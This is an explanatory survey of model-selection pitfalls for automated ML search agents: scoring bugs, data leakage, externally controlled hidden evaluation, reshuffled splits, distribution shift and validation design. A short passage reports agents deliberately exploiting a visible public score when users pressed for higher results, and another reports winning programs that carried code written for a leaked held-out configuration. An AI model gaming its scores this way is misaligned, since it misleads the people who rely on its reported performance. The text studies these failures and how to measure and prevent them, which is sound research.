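Hambardzumyan and colleagues give a real example of a bug that produced a perfect score. In a competition based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, the task is to predict whether the first chatbot won, the second won, or the two tied. The metric is log loss,

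L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c yᵢ_c ln pᵢ_c,

where pᵢ_c is the probability the program gives to outcome c in case i, and yᵢ_c is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and a perfect program scores 0. The agent's code stored the outcomes as names but told the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. No name matched a number, so every y was 0, and so was the loss, whatever the program predicted.

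The researchers demonstrate this with three cases in which the program gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The true outcome has a probability of 0.3 each time, so the correct loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20. Giving all three outcomes equal probability would have scored better, at 1.10. The faulty code reports 0, the lowest possible log loss, so even a flawless program could only tie with this one. A greedy agent would base all its further work on the faulty program.

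Selection makes such bugs more harmful than their frequency suggests, because a bug that improves a program's score can put it at the top of the ranking, while one that worsens the score only wastes that program. If 2% of programs had a bug that produced a perfect score, a search of 100 programs would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of including at least one of them. More validation data reduces the effect of luck on scores, but it would not remove the effect of the bug.

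### Leakage

A program can compute its score correctly and still mislead if information about the validation answers has reached the model. Often this happens because some records are related. Suppose a clinic has photographed many skin lesions more than once, and a random split puts different photographs of the same lesion in the training and validation data. Of 1,000 validation photographs, 200 show a lesion that also appears in training. Program A memorises individual lesions, while program B relies more on general features:

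| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 800 photographs of new lesions | 640 (80%) | 656 (82%) |
| Right on 200 photographs of lesions seen in training | 200 (100%) | 168 (84%) |
| Validation score | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy on new patients | 80% | 82% |

Leakage inflates A's validation score by 4 points and B's by 0.4, so A scores higher in validation although it is 2 points worse on new patients. The ranking is wrong whenever more than a ninth of the validation photographs show lesions that also appear in the training data. Exact duplicates have the same effect. Keeping all of a patient's photographs on the same side of the split removes this leak.

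The problem is worse when each program makes its own split. Program A would score 84% with the random split and about 80% with a split by patient. An agent that wrote both versions would keep the one with the random split, even though the models are equally good.

Leakage can also occur when a program preprocesses the whole dataset before splitting it. A common way to turn postcodes into numbers is to replace each one with the average label of its records. If the program computes those averages before the split, each validation record's own label is part of the number the model receives. Suppose the labels are coin flips and each postcode has two records. In about half of the postcodes the two labels match, so the average is 0 or 1 and reveals both labels. In the rest the average is 0.5, and the model has to guess. The model would score about 75% in validation on labels that nobody can predict.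 Subtracting a column's overall mean before splitting also uses the validation records, but it usually does little harm because it involves no labels.

Benchmarks can have leaks of their own. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* lists three MLE-bench tasks, on kidney tissue, smartphone positioning and gesture recognition, in which the files given to the agent contain the test answers in some form. The benchmark's maintainers have documented the faults but postponed repairs to avoid invalidating existing leaderboard entries. A small validation-test gap doesn't prove that a solution is free of such leakage, because if the training files contain the same kind of information, a model that relies on it will do well on both validation and test data.

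Test data can also leak through a pretrained model, even when the labels are hidden from the agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best recorded result on 11 of them. They then checked the code by hand and found data contamination or another unfair advantage in five of the 11. In a code-generation task, for instance, every run used a language model whose training data probably included the benchmark's problems.

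Some agents deliberately exploit a visible score. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports this in 403 of 1,326 runs in which users repeatedly asked for a higher score.

### Taking the scoring away from the agent

Hambardzumyan and colleagues presented the agent AIRA2 in March 2026. Software outside the agent's control, rather than the programs themselves, computes the scores, using the same examples and metric for every program. The researchers divide each task's labelled data into three parts. The agent trains its models on 80% of the data. Scores on another 10%, the search set, guide the search, and scores on the last 10%, the selection set, determine which program to submit. The agent never sees the search set's labels. The researchers call this method Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

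They tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench tasks with Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight GPUs, and compared it with a version in which programs chose their own splits and reported their own scores. The results are mean percentile ranks:

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| External scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Programs score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

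With external scoring, results kept improving after the first day. Between 24 and 72 hours, the mean rank rose on 24 of the 30 tasks and fell on two. A version with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved, but only from 81.5 to 83.1. When programs scored themselves, progress stopped. Over the same period, the mean rank fell by 0.5 points and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. This looks more like a plateau than a decline, although the researchers describe it as the decline that Toledo and colleagues first reported.

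The protocol adds 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours according to the paper's text, but 15.0 and 19.7 according to its results table. An unequal number of runs may explain the discrepancy. The full system's medal rates are all consistent with 90 runs, the expected total for three runs on each of 30 tasks, but the self-scoring version's rates are consistent with 101. Some tasks probably had extra runs and so counted for more in a simple average. Weighting every task equally could produce the smaller figures. Alternatively, the text may count only the gain from external scoring when the search set is also used to make the final choice. The separate selection set would then account for the remaining 2.0 and 1.3 points. Either way, the effect is large relative to the standard error of the difference, which is about 5.5 points.

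Most of the difference was already present after three hours, which suggests that bad scores were misleading the agent within the first few hours. If self-scoring mainly caused agents to overfit during long searches, the difference should have started small and grown.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy scoring, not overfitting, caused the earlier decline, whereas Zheng and colleagues blamed overfitting and distribution shift for wrong rankings. The main evidence for noise is a comparison of two ways of making AIRA2's final choice. If the programs had overfitted to the search set, choosing by their scores on it should have produced worse picks than choosing by their scores on the selection set, which the search did not use. But choosing by search-set scores worked almost as well, and the programs chosen that way kept improving on the test data.

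This is good evidence that little overfitting occurred under external scoring, but weaker evidence about the earlier agents, which worked under different conditions. External scoring evaluates every program on the same examples, replaces the agent's scoring code, hides the validation labels and adds a separate set for the final choice. The main experiment switched all four changes on or off together. Comparing the two final choices isolates the effect of the last change, which was small, but doesn't separate the effects of the other three. An agent that scores itself can see its validation labels, so some of its programs may train on them, which would be a crude form of overfitting. The term "noise" here also includes both random effects, such as a lucky split, and repeatable errors, such as a bug that reports a perfect score on any split.

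The protocol also has drawbacks. It removes a fifth of the labelled data from training, and the researchers did not retrain the winner on all the data before submitting it. Someone also has to prepare the splits for each task, although the researchers expect agents to be able to do this themselves. The experiment does not test the protocol under distribution shift. The search and selection sets both come from the data available before the test, so their scores would be equally misleading if the test cases came from a different source.

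### A hidden validation set that helped little

External scoring made much less difference in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, published in October 2026. The selection gap in that study was 1.9 percentile points for one long session (95% interval 0.8 to 3.2) and 6.8 for independent attempts (4.3 to 9.6), so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason for the long session's smaller gap is that its scores were comparable with each other. The long sessions mostly built one pipeline and kept modifying it, reusing the same code to load and split data, while independent attempts each designed their own validation.

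The researchers then tried to reduce the gap between independent attempts, with GLM 5.2 on 29 tasks and 12 hours per run. They compared four conditions:

- In the unchanged condition, each attempt designed its own validation.
- In the second condition, the prompt added strict rules for validation, meant to reduce leakage.
- The third was the shared starting point described earlier, in which all later attempts built on one session's simple solution and its split.
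- In the fourth, the surrounding software set aside a fixed validation set and hid its labels from the agent.

The results are mean percentile ranks, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Condition | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.6 (60.3–64.6) | 68.0 (66.7–69.3) | 5.4 (3.7–7.4) |
| Strict rules | 63.7 (59.9–67.0) | 67.6 (66.2–68.7) | 3.8 (0.9–7.3) |
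| Shared starting point | 61.2 (58.9–63.8) | 63.3 (61.3–65.4) | 2.0 (1.1–2.9) |
| Hidden validation set | 61.6 (59.7–64.4) | 66.0 (63.4–68.1) | 4.5 (2.4–5.9) |

None of the three changes clearly improved the submitted solutions. Strict rules gave the highest mean, but its interval is wide, and in a separate test the same rules didn't improve the average single attempt (54.5 with them, 55.2 without). Only the shared starting point clearly narrowed the gap, but it also weakened the best solution.

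The hidden validation set reduced the gap by about one point, but the submitted solutions ranked one point lower. If the errors in the two conditions are independent, the 95% interval for the change in rank runs from roughly −4 to +2, which rules out a gain close to 15 points in this setting. The best available solutions were also about two points lower, possibly because the models had less training data. The researchers regard this condition as the best that such a split could achieve, because a person had to write the splitting code for each task.

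With hidden labels and a common validation set, the remaining selection gap was similar in the two studies, at 4.5 points here and about 4 in AIRA2. The studies differ mainly in how much harm self-scoring did. Here the gap was only 5.4 points without the hidden set, so there was much less for external scoring to fix.

Several differences in design could explain this. Independent attempts use validation scores only for the final choice, whereas AIRA2 also uses them to choose which programs to develop further. A false perfect score can therefore waste much more of AIRA2's search. Each independent attempt could take up to six hours and produced a single submission, so there were few candidates and few chances to select one with a faulty score. The October study also required every attempt to write one number to a file, using the task's own metric, and sent the agent back to work if the file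 was unreadable. That probably prevented some of the errors that external scoring would otherwise have removed. The two studies also used different language models, and neither tested which of these differences mattered.

### Fixed and reshuffled splits

In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that using a new random split for each candidate often works better than scoring every candidate on the same examples. AIRA2's results might suggest the opposite. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues studied conventional tuning, where the candidates are different settings of one learning algorithm. In that setting, the same trusted code draws every split and computes every score, so only the choice of examples varies.

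Reshuffling can help because similar candidates tend to get the same examples right by chance. Suppose ten settings for one method have a true accuracy of 85%, and ten for another have 84%. On a fixed validation set, chance raises or lowers all the scores in a group together. If this shared error has a standard deviation of one point and is independent between the groups, the worse group scores higher about 24% of the time. If each setting instead gets its own validation set, with little overlap between them, the 20 errors are nearly independent. At least one setting in the better group will then probably get a good score, and the top-scoring setting comes from the worse group only about 11% of the time.

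Reshuffling is harmful when all the candidates share the same luck. If the same hard examples lower all 20 scores equally, a fixed validation set always ranks the better group first, but reshuffling would still pick the worse one about 11% of the time. The earlier calculation, in which separate splits reduced the recovered gain from 89% to 70%, assumed this shared luck.

Nagler and colleagues derive a bound on the expected loss from choosing the wrong setting. The bound reflects both effects of reshuffling, which makes a bad setting more likely to win by luck, but also a good one. The benefit can outweigh the harm when many settings are nearly as good as the best and the errors of neighbouring settings are only weakly correlated. In simulations with a simple curved loss function, repeated 10,000 times for each combination of conditions, reshuffling helped when the curve was fairly flat and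 the errors were not too strongly correlated. It hurt when the errors were strongly correlated, and on steeper curves it began to hurt at weaker correlations.

The effect of reshuffling also depends on the type of validation. With a single holdout containing a fraction α of the data, reshuffling multiplies the correlation between two candidates' errors by α, so for a 20% holdout the correlation falls to a fifth. In k-fold cross-validation, every example is used for validation once however the folds are drawn, so in large samples reshuffling should change almost nothing. Consistent with this, reshuffling in the benchmark experiments greatly improved results for a single holdout, often to about the level of five-fold cross-validation, which needs five times as many training runs.

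This makes lucky folds a less convincing explanation for AIRA2's large gain. If the self-scoring programs had all run five-fold cross-validation correctly on the same data, differences between their folds should have mattered little. Bugs, mismatched metrics and badly designed splits are more likely causes, as are programs that took the shortcut of scoring on one small holdout. AIRA2's comparison doesn't show whether using the same validation examples for every program helped, because the scoring code changed at the same time. An experiment could settle this by scoring every program with trusted software, using a fixed split in some runs and a new split for each program in others.

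Reshuffling is harder to combine with hidden labels, though. An example held back from one program would be training data for the next, so an agent that can read its training data would soon see most of the labels. Trusted software could keep all the labels and do the training itself, but then the agent couldn't inspect labelled examples to work out why its programs fail.

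## How distribution shift changes scores and rankings

The remedies described so far, from larger validation sets to external scoring, do not correct for distribution shift. A shift can change the ranking of the solutions as well as their scores, depending on which kinds of input each solution gets wrong and how much more or less common those inputs become.

### Kinds of shift

Write x for an input, such as a photograph of a leaf, and y for its label, healthy or diseased. The probability of each combination factors in two ways:

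p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the probability of a label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, the validation photographs might come from greenhouses and most of the test photographs from open fields, while a leaf with a given appearance is equally likely to be diseased in either set.

In label shift, the share of each class, p(y), changes while the appearance of each class, p(x | y), does not. An outbreak could raise the share of diseased leaves from 10% to 40% without changing what a diseased leaf looks like.

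In concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes. If agronomists start to count light spotting as disease, the same photograph gets a different label.

Real changes often combine these shifts. A model trained on last year's house sales will meet new neighbourhoods (covariate shift) and new prices for the same kind of house (concept shift). A new hospital may stain and scan its tissue samples differently and also treat sicker patients. A model can also rely on something that is present only because of how the data was collected. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink would be missing if a clinic ran the classifier before a doctor had seen the patient. Ribeiro and Zhou, in *Scalable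 Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, consider hidden factors that affect both inputs and labels. When such a factor changes, neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the result.

### Shift as a covariance

Let p(x) be the density of inputs in the validation data and q(x) their density in the test data. The weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

is 5 for inputs that are five times as common in the test data. Let ℓ(x) be a model's expected loss on input x, which for a classifier can be its chance of being wrong. Under covariate shift, ℓ(x) is the same in both datasets, so

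test loss = ∫ q(x) ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p(x) w(x) ℓ(x) dx = E[wℓ],

where E is the average over the validation distribution. The weights average 1, because E[w] = ∫ q(x) dx = 1. Subtracting the validation loss E[ℓ] gives

test loss − validation loss = E[wℓ] − E[w]E[ℓ] = Cov(w, ℓ).

A model's average loss rises when inputs on which it has high loss become more common. Even a large change in the inputs does not raise the average if the change is unrelated to the loss. This may be partly why the size of a shift only loosely predicts the increase in loss. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) studies models that imitate a climate simulation, and compares their increase in error with a statistical distance between the old and new inputs. The correlation was positive for every region, physical process and season, but ranged from only 0.21 to 0.57.

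The same formula holds for label shift with w(y) = q(y)/p(y). For concept shift, the weight depends on both the input and the label, and estimating it requires new labels. The formula also requires that every kind of test input occur in the validation data. If one kind is missing, the validation score contains no information about it.

To compare two models, let D = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ be the difference between their losses. Applying the formula to each and subtracting gives

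difference on test data = E[D] + Cov(w, D).

If model 1 has the lower validation loss, E[D] is negative. The order flips when Cov(w, D) is larger than model 1's lead, −E[D].

### An example with two groups

Suppose the validation data are 90% group A and 10% group B, while the test data are half and half:

| | Group A | Group B | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
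| Model 2 | 92% | 80% | 90.8% | 86.0% |
| Weight w | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | | |

Model 1's error rate is 8.5% in validation. Weighting its errors to match the test data gives 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 22.5%, so the covariance is 14.0 points. Model 2's error rate rises from 9.2% to 14.0%, a covariance of 4.8 points. Model 1's error rate is therefore 0.7 points lower than model 2's in validation but −0.7 + (14.0 − 4.8) = 8.5 points higher on the test data. An agent that selects by validation score picks model 1 and gets 8.5 points less test accuracy than it would with model 2.

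A much smaller shift would also reverse the order. Model 1 is 3 points better than model 2 on group A and 20 points worse on group B, so the two tie when group B makes up 3/23 of the data, or about 13%. At 15%, model 2 is ahead, but by less than half a point.

A covariate shift can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on some kinds of input. The difference between them on the test data equals E[wD], and the weights w cannot be negative, so a model that is at least as good as the other on every kind of input cannot fall behind when the mix of inputs changes.

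### Why more validation data doesn't help

Unlike the winner's curse, the error from a shift doesn't shrink as the validation set grows. A larger sample from the old distribution only measures E[D] more precisely, and E[D] in the example is −0.7 points at any sample size. Extra data therefore makes the wrong choice more likely. If the two models' errors within each group are independent, model 1 gets the higher score on about 70% of validation sets with 1,000 cases, 96% of those with 10,000, and practically all of those with 100,000. Repeated cross-validation and hidden labels don't help either, because the scores still measure performance on the old mix.

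The validation set in this example contains the information needed to choose the right model. About 100 of its 1,000 cases come from group B, and model 2 leads on those by 20 points, with a standard error of about 6. Reweighting the groups would put model 2 first, provided someone knows how common group B will be.

Sometimes validation data lacks information about the places where a model will be tested. ALFRED is a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows written instructions in virtual rooms. Its "unseen" validation rooms differ from the training rooms, and its unseen test rooms differ from both. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that its new model completed 13.8% of tasks in the unseen validation rooms, compared with 12.55% for an earlier model, ABP. In the unseen test rooms, the new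 model completed 8.57% and ABP completed 15.43%.

Chance could explain the validation lead, because retraining the same kind of model with a new random seed changed its success rate by about 3 points. It less convincingly explains the deficit of nearly 7 points on the test. Kim and colleagues suspect they had fitted their design to the validation rooms. Testing more instructions in those rooms would have given a more exact success rate there, but estimating how the models do in rooms generally would have required more rooms. ABP scored higher on validation in familiar rooms (42.9% against 40.9%), so choosing by the easier validation set would have led to the better model in this case.

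### Rankings that survived

In many experiments, distribution shift has lowered scores a lot but barely changed the rankings. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by drawing images from the original sources and copying the original labelling procedures. Across models from about a decade of research, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Most models kept nearly the same rank, but the top ImageNet model dropped to third place as its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the fourth-place model moved up to first.

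To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let L_S be a model's error on the old test set, L_D its true error on the old distribution, and L_D′ and L_S′ the same quantities for the new data. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The last bracket, sampling error, is only about one point with 10,000 images. The first is overfitting to the old test set through years of reuse. If it were large, later models should have lost the most, because they followed more years of tuning on that set. Instead, each point gained on the old ImageNet test set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was about 1.7 points. That leaves the middle bracket, distribution shift. When the researchers used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the original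 ImageNet test set. A slight difference in how people filtered photographs had therefore lowered every score by more than 10 points.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to more than 3,000 models and to larger shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on held-out data from the old distribution. Before fitting a line they applied the probit transform, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The fit was often very close. Under the normal model used earlier, each R² (the share of variance that the line explains) converts into a pairwise accuracy:

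| Shift | R² | Implied pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to its rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 98% |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 to the worst region in 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 96% |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 89% |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 76% |

These percentages, like the earlier figure for agent-written programs, are probably too optimistic for a search agent's final choice, because its best few programs have similar scores, as the top four on ImageNet do.

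*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites an explanation by Mania and Sra of why models can keep their order under distribution shift. Mania and Sra argue that the shifts in common benchmarks are mild and that a more accurate model seldom fails on an example that a less accurate one gets right. The second condition means that D rarely changes sign from one input to another, and if it never did, no reweighting could reverse the order.

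### Rankings that did not survive

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, most clearly in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which a model must detect tumours and the test images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing on this task, to about 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

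D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the old distribution. Epidemic forecasting is an example. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/d, where β is the transmission rate and d is how many days a person stays infectious. Only this rate can be estimated from early data, and it is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and d = 10 and when β = 0.7 and d = 2. Both versions therefore fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second about 4.5%.

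The researchers found the same pattern in real genetic data. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that a model needs only one from each cluster, and it hardly matters which. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure with different choices of variants and trained them on mostly British participants. All did about equally well on new British data, but their scores on "non-British" participants varied much more. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, which means that the better of two predictors on British data would also be the better one on "non-British" data about 55% of the time.

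With underspecification, models that perform well after the shift and models that perform badly get similar validation scores. Choosing among the top-scoring models is then close to random, and the selection gap can be large even though the scores are accurate for the old distribution.

A model with a higher validation score can also perform worse on data from a new distribution. Teney and colleagues explain that some features predict the label everywhere, while others, such as the background of a photograph, predict it only in the old distribution. Using one more feature that works only in the old distribution always lowers the loss on old data, but it can raise the loss on new data. On Camelyon17, they took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy at the old hospitals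 had lower accuracy at the new one. These reversals were among versions with nearly equal accuracy at the old hospitals.

The trend disappeared when the researchers pooled all the networks and plotted only the versions trained for ten passes, which suggests that earlier studies could have missed it. An agent that uses validation scores to decide when to stop training faces the same risk within a single run. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a reversal on digit images by combining wrong training labels with colour as a misleading clue. The usual positive relation returned when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the model memorised the wrong ones.

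Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, looked at what this means for choosing models. Their datasets came in several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and one domain was always kept for the test. They compared three ways of selecting a model:

- Validating on held-out examples from the training domains works if the test domain is similar to them.
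- Leaving out one training domain at a time works if the test domain is another draw from the same family of domains.
- Validating on the test domain itself is an oracle, which they limited to 20 queries per method.

Without data from the test domain, nobody can check which assumption about the shift holds. "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports that, across 45,900 trained networks, ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new domains. Some of the advantages that earlier papers reported may therefore have come from how researchers tuned and selected their models.

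### Reversals inside an average

A linear trend over a whole test set can hide subsets where the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched test sets for large subsets on which models with better scores on the old data do worse. In one experiment, 1,800 models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether a scan showed any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth. The correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 on a subset with about three quarters of the scans. Because the overall trend was positive, the better models' gains on the remaining quarter must have outweighed their losses on the rest. The largest subsets with a clear negative correlation covered about half of the examples in a set of online comments, 25% to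 40% in tissue images, and 6% in a test on sketches.

The researchers chose each subset to make the correlation as low as possible, so some reversal is unsurprising. To guard against pure chance, they tested the subset on models that hadn't been used to choose it, and random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. In terms of the covariance formula, they found weights that would reverse the order, but this doesn't show that a real hospital will have patients in those proportions. The chest X-ray subset also looks much like the full set. Conditions of the lung's lining were more common in it (68% against 61%), but that difference is too small for a doctor to recognise in advance which patients belong to the subset.

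The press has also reported a stronger version of this result. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. Those percentages refer to subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. At −0.3, the model with the higher old score would still be better in about 40% of pairs, so the ranking is misleading on such a subset but not completely reversed.

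*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) challenges the choice of benchmarks. It derives conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on unstable clues. Under those conditions, accuracy before and after the shift should not have a strong positive correlation, yet it does in most of the leading benchmarks. If the paper is right, the linear trends are real but come largely from shifts that leave the unstable clues intact. An engineer couldn't then assume that model rankings will survive a shift that breaks those clues.

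### AI-written programs on new configurations

Most of this evidence comes from models that people designed. For programs written by AI, a useful baseline is how often an apparent improvement fails on ordinary held-out data. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) compares 611 final programs from a search with the first programs the search wrote for the same tasks. Of the final programs, 609 were better on validation data and 586 were better on held-out data, so about 4% failed to improve on held-out data. The median gain was only slightly smaller on held-out data, at 2.95 points compared with 3.21 on validation data.

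Changing the workload has had modest effects on scores in processor design. *MOSAIC* (2026) compares language-model systems that search for better designs, using seven programs to guide the search and three others to test the result. For the nine earlier setups, instructions per cycle were 1.0% to 2.4% lower on the held-out programs. The drop was 0.31% for the paper's own system, which also had the best held-out result. These gaps differ by at most about two percentage points, so they could reverse the ranking only of designs that perform almost equally well.

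The failures were more serious in Gallego's GPU experiments. Of the 53 programs that ran at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 12 (23%) were slower than the original or gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration, so selection had replaced a better program with a worse one. Each model had only one run per task, so the true rate could be quite different, and some of the slowdowns were only a few per cent. The 23% also can't be compared directly with the baseline's 4%, because the tasks differ too much.

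One of the 12 closely resembles the two-group example. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program for simulating magnetism that was about 4% slower than the original on the two larger grids used in the search. It won because it was much faster on the smallest grid, which raised its average. It was 6% slower than the original on a held-out grid whose size was between those of the two larger grids.

In another task, the programs sort numbers into buckets. The numbers used for local scoring were spread evenly across the buckets, but most of the held-out numbers fell into a few. One program's speed-up fell from 8.4 times to 1.2 times on the held-out data, and another's fell from 6.9 to 1.02. The local scores greatly overstated the speed-ups, though both programs were still at least slightly faster than the original.

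A held-out configuration measures performance under shift only if the agent doesn't know it in advance. In three tasks, the description accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning programs contained code written specially for it. All four passed the held-out test. When Gallego repeated the searches without revealing the configurations, that special code no longer appeared. In one of the tasks, GPT-5.5's original winner had run 2.31 times as fast as the starting program on the held-out configuration, while its winner from the repeated search ran 0.68 times as fast.

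## Building a validation set that resembles the test set

One way to deal with distribution shift is to build a validation set that differs from the training data in the same way the test set does. How closely anyone can do this depends on what they know about the test cases. Sometimes they know only that the cases will come from next month, or from new hospitals. In a Kaggle-style competition, an agent also has the test inputs, but not their labels. Occasionally someone can label a few test cases in advance.

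### Splitting by time

Suppose an app must predict how long restaurant orders will take to cook, and the test set is next month's orders. A random split puts orders from the same evening in both the training and validation data. If a kitchen was short-staffed that evening, the model can learn from the training orders that cooking was slow, which raises its validation score but won't help it predict next month's orders. A random split also hides gradual changes, because the training and validation data cover the same dates.

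A time split uses earlier records for training and later ones for validation. With six months of data, an engineer might train on the first five and validate on the sixth, then repeat this with earlier cut-off dates to get more scores. If the test period starts two weeks after the training data end, the validation period should also start after a two-week gap.

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters on eight datasets, four from Kaggle and four from a large technology company. It compared four kinds of model on later records and on random ones, keeping the training, validation and test sets the same sizes. Performance on the later records was worse overall and varied more between runs. The ranking of the models also changed. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, lost some of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets. The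 researchers suggest that it may have been exploiting leakage over time in the random splits. Many older benchmarks can't be used to test for this. Of the 100 datasets *TabReD* reviewed, 53 probably change over time, but only 15 have the timestamps needed for a time split.

A random validation split can produce better final models than validating on the latest records before the test period, which is TabReD's approach and seems the logical choice. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept TabReD's later test sets and changed only how the earlier data were divided between training and validation. The random split improved test performance by 2.17% on average across 11 methods.

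The main reason is that a time split removes the most recent records from training, and these tend to resemble the test data most. In a separate experiment with three methods, Cai and Ye kept the validation set fixed and moved the training data closer to the test period, which improved performance by 1.62%. Improving validation by making the time between training and validation data more like the time between training and test data gained only 0.59%.

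Cai and Ye propose validating on the oldest records instead, so that the newest remain available for training. This improved performance by 2.18%, about as much as the random split did, with more consistent scores. Their standard deviation was 17% higher than with TabReD's split, compared with 154% higher for the random split. The method relies on data changing at a fairly steady rate, without a sudden recent change, so that predicting backwards in time is about as hard as predicting forwards.

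A random split can therefore produce a better model and still overstate how well it will do. An engineer could instead compare candidates on a time split and retrain the chosen one on all the data. The retrained model would have no validation score of its own, and the engineer would have to decide beforehand how long to train it.

Giving a search agent the same validation instruction for every task can rule out a suitable split. Toledo and colleagues prompted their agents to use five-fold cross-validation on every task. In MLE-bench's fashion task, where the test set is the last seven days of purchases, random folds would put purchases from the same week in both the training and validation data.

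### Splitting by group

A group split keeps all the records from one patient, hospital or camera on the same side. As the skin-lesion example showed, a random split can let a model score well by recognising individuals. It also makes the score look more precise than it is. If accuracy varies between hospitals with standard deviation σ_G, and the validation data contain n scans from G hospitals, the standard error of the estimated accuracy at hospitals in general is roughly

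√(σ²_G/G + p(1 − p)/n).

With 10,000 scans from 20 hospitals, an average accuracy of 85% and a standard deviation between hospitals (σ_G) of 4 points, the standard error of the average accuracy is 0.96 points. Treating the scans as independent would give 0.36 points. Even an unlimited number of scans from the same 20 hospitals would only reduce the standard error to 0.89 points.

A group split is appropriate when the groups in the test set do not appear in the training data, which an agent can often check by comparing the identifiers in the two files. If most test patients also appear in the training data, a group split makes validation harder than the test, and the agent could reject a model that makes good use of a patient's history.

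### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ecologists have argued for years about how to split data by place. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict forest biomass from satellite and environmental data, using measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. They divided the measured area into about 60,000 squares one kilometre wide. The model explained 53% of the variation in biomass in random ten-fold cross-validation, but only 14% when they grouped the squares into 44 regional clusters and held out whole clusters. In the cluster test, its typical error was 77.5 tonnes per hectare, compared with 82 for predicting the average everywhere.

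Nearby forests tend to be alike, so with random folds almost every validation square has similar neighbours in the training data. To see how much the model depended on these neighbours, Ploton and colleagues removed all training squares within a set distance of each validation square. The share of variation the model explained fell from 50% with no squares removed to about 15% at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the full model at every distance. The satellite and environmental data apparently helped mainly by indicating where a square was.

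Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could compute a model's real error over the whole area. For each of three sampling patterns, they drew 500 training samples of 500 map squares each. Random cross-validation estimated the error almost without bias when the squares were evenly or randomly spread, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error because they tested the model far from its training data, while most of the map was close to a training square.

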